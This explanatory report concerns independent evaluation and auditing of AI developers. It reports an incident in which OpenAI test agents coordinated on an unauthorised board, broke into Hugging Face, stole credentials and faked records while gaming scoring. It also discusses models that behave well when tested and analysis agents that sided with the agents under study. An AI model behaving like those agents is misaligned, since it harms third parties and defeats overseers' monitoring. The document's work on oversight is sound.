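Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the company's models as of 15 July, including an internal one called Model 2 that Anthropic has no plans to release. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed two sections of the report, on very different terms:

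| | Misalignment, 20 October | Automated research, 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Anthropic's internal version of the report | A private version of the report, internal data and staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto publication or redact any part | To redact non-public information |
| Where METR agreed | The risk was low | The risk of catastrophe from the July models was low |
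| Where METR disagreed | Parts of the method | Whether the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold |

Anthropic divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from many of the remaining faults. Another claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Reviewers should examine that claim especially carefully, because every other estimate leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of.

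A reviewer can examine much of a safety claim without running a test. For example, Anthropic claims that its models have no severe, pervasive fault that it has missed. It supports this with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the specific training its July models received, and its alignment tests. Anthropic considers such a fault "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line alone, and "very unlikely" overall.

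Whether that step is sound depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds of a hidden fault, and that each line alone would lower the chance to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the lines are independent, their effects multiply, and the odds fall to 1 to 256 (1 to 4⁴), a chance of about 0.4%. If one flaw undermines all four lines equally, they amount to a single piece of evidence and the chance stays at 20%.

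A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test could make both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models look better than they should, but it would not affect what Anthropic knows about how it trained the July models. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, so a reviewer has to work out how much of the argument would still hold if they do.

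Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They had only the report, so they could assess its reasoning but could not check the records behind it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes but did not alter the conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

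**Automated research.** METR had much more information in November. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews between 12 August and 29 October. This let METR compare Anthropic's public claim with its private one.

Anthropic publicly claimed a significant speed-up from AI, but by a factor of less than two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate but didn't show how close that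 estimate was to two, a problem that only someone with both versions could have found.

METR also made its own estimate. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team treated the available evidence with varying degrees of trust:

- Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.
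- In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. People can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run.
- METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish, because Anthropic redacted it.

A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team, so its verdict was much less certain than "twice as fast" suggests.

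There was also a lot that METR could not check. It neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to trust Anthropic's scores for them, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Readers can check even less. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

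Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Ajeya Cotra of METR was less tentative about the threshold than her colleagues were in their review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as writing that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

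### Reviewing an experiment before it counts

METR's reviews of the August report came more than two months after its publication, so they could influence only later reports. The 2025 review of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss came before the model's release, while OpenAI could still revise the evidence.

OpenAI argued that even deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss were less capable than o3, a model it already offered. This assumes that OpenAI trained the dangerous versions at least as well as a real attacker would. If it did not, the experiment did not measure the worst case. The argument also assumes that o3 is a fair comparison. OpenAI can monitor and withdraw o3, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, and attackers can keep improving them as better methods appear.

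Outside reviewers were well placed to challenge the first assumption because they could read OpenAI's training method and say where a capable attacker would do better. OpenAI adopted some of their recommendations before relying on the experiment and rejected others. On 23 October 2025, after the release, METR published its own account of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, according to the entry in METR's *Updates*.

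The reviewers did not repeat the experiment, so their work supports OpenAI's method more than its measurements. Even so, correcting a flawed experiment is more useful before a release than after it, especially when the release cannot be undone.

### A fuller audit

METR agreed to review particular sections of Anthropic's report. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social effects such as addiction to AI. For each, auditors would check the company's claims and then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

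Outside auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its AI systems. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component properly and then draws a conclusion about the whole company. For example, a model may pass every test while the company stores its weights insecurely.

Their AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, describe how much confidence an audit can justify:

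| Level | What auditors rely on | What a favourable audit could support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mostly about one system | The system has the stated properties, if the company's information is right | The best current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less of the company's word, and a view of the whole company | The company manages its main risks roughly as it says | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
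| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and procedures | The same, with less room for the company to mislead the auditors | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception that would matter | The conclusion holds even if the company tried to deceive the auditors | Not yet feasible |

Higher levels require deeper access, including model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff. The length of an audit depends partly on what it examines. Brundage and colleagues want periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would continuously monitor what changes daily. An audit's findings would lapse once their assumptions no longer held.

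Practice has changed since January. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, so it covers the companies and not just their models. In its November work at Anthropic, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 requires. But it relied on records that Anthropic selected and scores that Anthropic measured, and it covered only some of the four kinds of risk. It is fairer to place this work between AAL-1 and AAL-2 than to say that anyone has completed a full AAL-2 audit.

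A recent error at Anthropic shows why outside checks will be hard to take much further. After several of its models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material for METR, so an outsider's request helped Anthropic correct its account. But if a company acting in good faith can overlook relevant records, an auditor who receives only what the company selects has little chance of noticing what a dishonest company leaves out.

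### Can AI auditing work like accounting?

Financial auditors check a company's accounts against detailed rules that the company did not write. AI safety has few such rules. For example, METR and Anthropic agreed that a risk was "low", but no common standard defines what probability of catastrophe counts as low, so they could still disagree about how large the risk was.

Auditors can instead use a company's own policy as the standard, but the company can change that policy. For example, Anthropic's August report includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. The update may have been justified, since early thresholds are often vague. Still, an auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its current policy will not notice if that policy has become weaker.

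Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to set their own measures and criteria, and not just confirm the ones a company has chosen. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. It could make audits more consistent and expose careless ones, but it could not settle which practices make a powerful model safe, because nobody knows that yet.

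METR's review of the February report suggests that auditors can do useful work without waiting for an AI safety standard. By ordinary standards of evidence, they can already see that a missing answer is not a "no", or that a small survey is weak evidence about a catastrophe. This is enough to reject a bad argument, though certifying that an argument is sound may require more.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, though these ties do not show that any particular finding is wrong.

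AAL-3 and AAL-4 also need techniques that do not exist, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. They propose that governments, philanthropists and AI companies pay for the research while the leading companies run early trials. The plan is reasonable but may not succeed. Until it does, every audit will depend to some degree on the company's honesty, and that dependence matters most when a company intends to deceive its auditors.

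A favourable review may also give people more confidence than it should. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons, which The Next Web considered the most serious part (*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). That section concerns a gap of about eleven months, ending in April 2026, in the use of filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons. Someone who read only that METR agreed the risk was low could easily assume that METR had examined this gap too. They might also assume the verdict applied to Anthropic's newest models, although it concerned those of 15 July and appeared almost four months later.

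Brundage and colleagues would require every audit report to state its scope, its level of assurance (AAL), its reasoning and the conditions under which it remains valid. That would help careful readers, but others could mistake the AAL, which describes how thoroughly the auditors checked, for a measure of how safe the company is. A company could receive a damning report from an AAL-2 audit and still truthfully advertise that it had met a higher level of assurance than its competitors.

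## How do outsiders investigate after an AI system has caused harm?

After an AI system has caused harm, investigators have to work out what it did and why. They need its logs, its recorded reasoning and the recollections of the people who ran it. The company whose system failed usually has nearly all of this evidence. The most detailed public example of such an investigation is the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

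In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a highly persistent research model that it did not plan to release. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they reached production systems, credentials and some private data there. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

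### The agreement of 29 July

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions that OpenAI agreed the researchers could answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

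The agreement excluded several questions that matter more for preventing another attack. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

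METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth. The team worked on OpenAI's premises and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. The team could request data but not retrieve it directly, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the team's report.

The team also had no access to the research model that powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Cutting off access to a dangerous model is a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the most informative kind of experiment, in which the investigators would put the model back in the same situation with one thing changed, such as a task it could solve, to see whether it would still attack.

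### How two days became six

OpenAI and METR had planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI then invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Evidence | Effect on the account |
|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80 transcripts at first, then about 285, and late on the last day all 1.2 million entries from the message board | A draft without confident conclusions |
| 5 to 6 August | The same data, with more time and computing capacity | Approximate times for events, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
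| 15 to 16 August | About 1,200 more transcripts, some of which the team already had, for a total of about 1,300 | A chronology of the agents' joint projects, and the discovery that they had falsified parts of their records |

Each transcript contains one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. The agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, so the 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

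On 3 August the team asked for broader data, but said it could go ahead without it if the report explained what was missing. OpenAI chose to go ahead without the data because collecting it would take substantial time. During the second visit, the team checked how much was missing. It took 100 random messages from the board, found 15 about the attack, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It could find only three. OpenAI searched again and found six, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied the broader data, probably because it had now seen how much was missing.

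The team also corrected mistakes on the third visit. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others.

### Two reports on one attack

The outsiders' main finding, reported by Wijk and colleagues, was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had worked out the answers to their tasks within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compared this to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

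The evidence for this is good but rough. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, an AI classifier labeled about 60% as joining out of interest in the scoring and about 30% as looking for solutions or other agents' work. The team had no time to check these labels carefully.

Other findings are less open to interpretation. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined it anyway. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried to.

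OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the length of OpenAI's report as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outsiders' report. OpenAI drew on the outsiders' work, but the outsiders did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents.

OpenAI's report is the more damaging of the two about the company's own conduct, because it covers the period that the outsiders could not examine. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting unauthorised internet access. On 27 June staff traced a security alert to the hacking test, and according to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that it was not necessary to stop the test. Axios put these missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face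 breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing them, but no outsider has checked whether the list is complete.

OpenAI also had data that the outsiders lacked, which showed that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board came from those 198. This strongly supports the outsiders' answer to the seventh question, that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also found that unauthorised probing of computer systems had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had sometimes rewarded this probing.

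On some points the two reports are hard to reconcile:

- **Motive.** OpenAI's technical report emphasises that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, comes closer to the outsiders' view, since it explains that many agents already had the answer and kept going because of the scoring. The difference affects the remedy. Removing impossible tasks gives agents less reason to cheat, but a model that is used to deceiving whatever checks its work may do so elsewhere.
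- **Falsified records.** OpenAI writes that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The outsiders found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a command or its result. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the one OpenAI gave the outsiders, but the outsiders assumed that a real grader would have used the same transcripts.
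- **Stolen credentials.** Both reports describe an agent finding working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. The outsiders count two and OpenAI counts 14.

The two teams could have found such conflicts by comparing drafts, though this would have made their accounts less independent. They could also have published a joint list of differences afterwards.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim especially needs an outside check because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitors it used in its review. The result may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would catch a different kind of attack. Testing this was outside the inquiry's scope.

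### Evidence that agents altered, OpenAI selected and AI analysed

Wijk and colleagues discuss the weaknesses of their evidence at length. The first is that the agents under investigation had interfered with it. The team found falsified commands in about 7% of the transcripts, and these were small, obvious tests. It looked for subtler cases and found none, but a successful forgery would be hard to detect. The copy of the message board may also have been affected. OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board and could probably have edited the messages. The team thought this unlikely because it never saw an agent succeed in deleting a message and the agents had little reason to.

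The second weakness is that OpenAI chose the evidence. It found the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. This selection can show how the attack worked, but it may leave out agents that planned, hesitated or refused. The final set was much better because OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the main board during the test, a simple method that the outsiders could understand.

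The team checked the final set against another 100 random messages and found the likely source of 99 in its transcripts. It concluded that agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board. That is slightly more than the sample alone can support, because with one message in 100 unexplained, the missing share could be as high as 4.7% at 95% confidence. The check also covered only the main board. Some agents passed information elsewhere, though the team thought this was a small part of the total.

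The team relied solely on OpenAI's attestations for other facts, such as that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

Hugging Face's own records are the main evidence that OpenAI did not control. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes a 23-page report that Hugging Face published almost a month before OpenAI's. Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. The outsiders' transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access. But a victim's records cannot show the agents' reasoning or what they did inside OpenAI, and if a system did harm only within the company that built it, there would be no such records.

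The third weakness is that AI agents did most of the analysis. The team had little alternative, because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack.

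These analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of those agents had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first analysis had been too harsh, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

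Cotra told Axios that the team did not think the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm this. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Findings that people checked by hand or that rest on simple message counts are therefore more reliable than general impressions of how agents reasoned. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* asked whether the team could have used another company's model. Repeating some of the searches with one would be a fairly easy check, since a model from a different developer would be less likely to share the same bias. However, OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read its transcripts.

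### What METR had proposed

METR had published a plan for such inquiries just before the agreement with OpenAI, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises. Under the plan, companies would systematically record cases in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 cases across the major developers.

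Under this plan, investigators would first establish what happened, including whether the agents deceived people, worked together or would have gone further. To find the cause, they would then search the training data for similar behaviour, checking how often it had occurred and whether training had rewarded it. In the most thorough version, researchers would remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour disappeared. Finally, they would judge whether the developer's planned fixes dealt with the cause.

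For a full investigation, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and analyse training data. METR expected this to take weeks or months, and suggested narrower investigations to establish basic facts sooner. The OpenAI inquiry was of this narrower kind. It answered much of the first part of the plan but almost none of the second, and no one has yet independently checked OpenAI's account of the cause.

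### The comparison with air accidents

Critics on LessWrong objected that the team was too small and its scope too narrow, and one called for "NTSB-level access", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. Arnold and Llerena, who had earlier argued that the incident showed a need for better rules on sharing information, also took the board as their model. According to Common Dreams, they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff to examine AI systems, and can work with outside experts such as METR.

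| | The Hugging Face inquiry | An air-accident inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | OpenAI's agreement | The law |
| Scope | Seven questions, within dates set by OpenAI | Whatever the investigators consider relevant |
| Documents and data | OpenAI could refuse a request | Investigators can issue a subpoena, a legally binding demand |
| Witnesses | Researchers who agreed to talk | Investigators can compel testimony |
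| Keeping the evidence | The team used what OpenAI had kept | The aircraft's operator has a duty to preserve it |
| The system that failed | No access to the main model | Investigators can examine the aircraft |

With such powers, the investigators could have demanded the transcripts from May and June and questioned the staff who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June. They could also have sought supervised access to the main model, which OpenAI had locked away but not destroyed.

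Others wanted the government to investigate this incident. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a coalition's letter requesting an independent federal investigation supported by independent auditors. In the *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* from Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress complained that the company had not released the relevant logs and called for a full congressional investigation. Alabama opened an official investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026).

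A voluntary inquiry can start at once. METR and Redwood published their findings 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, while Congress would first have to create and staff a body like the one Arnold and Llerena propose. OpenAI was still investigating when the METR and Redwood team arrived, so its researchers could answer questions while their memories were fresh. The team found them forthcoming, whereas people who face a subpoena may speak more cautiously. OpenAI also gave the team much more time and data than it had first agreed to.

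METR was probably right to stay and publish the limits of what it could examine, provided that readers don't mistake the result for a full investigation. One LessWrong commenter argued that it should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that the agents' coordination had begun before the period it could properly examine. METR had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced that METR would take part. But withdrawing would have left the public with only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts, and METR would have given up the later visits that produced the best evidence.

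The voluntary arrangement also affected the report. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would have much less reason to worry about this, because companies could not refuse it access after a future incident.

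A slower compulsory inquiry could also follow a fast voluntary one. Air-accident investigators normally publish a preliminary account of the facts within weeks and their findings on the cause much later.

Legal powers would not have solved every problem at OpenAI, however, because some of the records the team needed did not exist. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them from moments when an agent checked the clock. Some of the agents' activity was missing because their working environments had reset. To prevent such gaps, developers would need to start keeping complete, timed logs before anything goes wrong, in a place their agents cannot reach.

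## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports what happened when someone else chose and paid the auditors.

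### The Gujarat experiment

Under the existing rules, auditors had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

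Working with the state regulator, the researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned about half of them at random to a new system:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
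- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. These are approximate shares of readings within the legal limit:

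| | According to auditors | According to the engineers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors tended to invent believable numbers. For soot and dust, 73% of their readings fell just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers' readings.

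Plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this result, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of plants' readings within the limit hardly changed.

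Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more honestly under the new one. This kind of bias can therefore come from an arrangement that gives lenient auditors more work, even if the people involved aren't dishonest.

### How far the result applies to AI

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. Duflo and colleagues expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with a fixed fee. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

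AI evaluation differs from Gujarat's pollution audits in several ways. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading and compare it with a legal limit, but two competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model's risk is "low". Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while AI has few evaluators with deep expertise in any one risk, so a random draw could easily pick a team without the right skills. Gujarat's regulator also had the power to enforce its rules, and in the year before the study it had the electricity or water cut off at about one plant in ten. Nobody has shown that AI evaluators fabricate results the way Gujarat's auditors did.

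Evaluators of AI systems also have an incentive to please their clients, and repeating some of their work is a remedy here too. A second team could re-run a random fifth of an evaluator's tests on the same checkpoint, without telling the evaluator beforehand which ones. This would catch careless or biased measurements, but not biased judgements about what the measurements mean.

### Ways of depending on a developer

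Evaluators disagree about fees. METR refuses them, and also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for their pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends charging a fair market price, on the grounds that a healthy evaluation industry has to pay its workers. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic is paying Accenture to embed evaluators but has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

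Even when an evaluator refuses fees, as METR does, the developer can still decide whether to invite it back. OpenAI also has some say over who examines it, because it has the right to approve Transluce's staff. Security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest are sensible reasons for this screening.

Journalists and critics have documented other ties, particularly in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Evaluators have disclosed several of these ties.

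| Tie | Documented example | What evaluators or developers do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing power | METR uses large amounts of free tokens from developers, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations | METR discloses this |
| Future access | The METR and Redwood team considered future invitations when drafting its report on the Hugging Face attack | The team disclosed this |
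| Shares | Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, as Bak-Coleman points out | Apollo Research takes staff with a financial interest in a company off its evaluation; Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold its equity |
| Jobs | One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks about a job there, according to Bak-Coleman | METR has a policy of reporting conflicts that it cannot remove |
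| Friendship | Besides its staff's social ties to AI company employees, METR shares a research centre with some of them, as Gyges notes | METR discloses this |

Free computing power ties an evaluator to a developer more closely than it seems to, because an evaluator that uses it for everyday research would have to replace it if the developer withdrew it. Evaluators can operate without a developer's money, but they need its permission to test an unreleased model, so their dependence on future access is even harder to deal with. Disclosing these ties helps readers judge a report but doesn't reduce the pressure on its writers.

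Tech Policy Press' funding plan notes that people who leave AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time, which leaves them with a conflict of interest. Barring them all would remove that conflict, but it would also exclude many of the people who best understand how these companies work.

### FrontierMath

Funding can also compromise a test. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that were kept unpublished so that developers could not train their models on them. Epoch AI reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved less than 2%. OpenAI then announced that its new model o3 had solved just over 25%. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and the public did not know this until the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

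Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November, but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians writing the problems that an AI company was funding the work, but many of them did not know. Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised after one of its contractors complained publicly.

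Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but the only safeguard was an unwritten promise not to do so. In the online discussion of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, one reader argued that breaking a written agreement would have carried a greater legal risk. Epoch AI also did harm by not disclosing that OpenAI had access to the answers, because readers could not take this into account when judging the o3 result.

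Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information from the start. It also began preparing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The second change is stronger because it lets Epoch AI check for an inflated score rather than only warn of one. But 50 problems are only enough to detect large inflation. A model that can solve 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on the set. Epoch AI could therefore detect that a score of 25% was inflated if the model's real ability was 2%, but probably not if it was 20%.

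### Competitors as evaluators

A developer's competitors have the skill and computing power to test its models, and they do not need its money. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety and alignment tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed to allow the tests. Both published their results that August.

Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI tested how often models state false facts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 made few errors, partly because they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

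Each company published a comparison in which its own models did worse on something, which is mildly reassuring. Still, their incentives were mixed. Each stood to gain if the other looked unsafe, but a harsh report could provoke one in return, and both benefited if the public believed the industry could regulate itself. The models were also already on sale, so the results could not delay their release.

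In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. Curi reports that some people consider this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. Such reviews would be especially difficult before release, when a developer has the most to lose by letting a competitor see its model.

### AEF-1 and the September letter

Evaluators have started to write common rules for themselves. Transluce's *Governance* dates the main standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, published it. The standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. For example, the developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One item on its checklist is whether anyone working on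 the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Early adopters of AEF-1 include METR in its *Frontier Risk Report*, Transluce in a mental health evaluation, and SecureBio in its published principles. Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI.

Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has serious gaps. The question about employment covers only people who hold both jobs at once, so it misses an evaluator who has just left the developer or finished consulting for it, or who is waiting for a job offer from it. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. That is why Bak-Coleman mentions Anthropic's investment in Goodfire, though the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control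 over Goodfire or still holds the shares.

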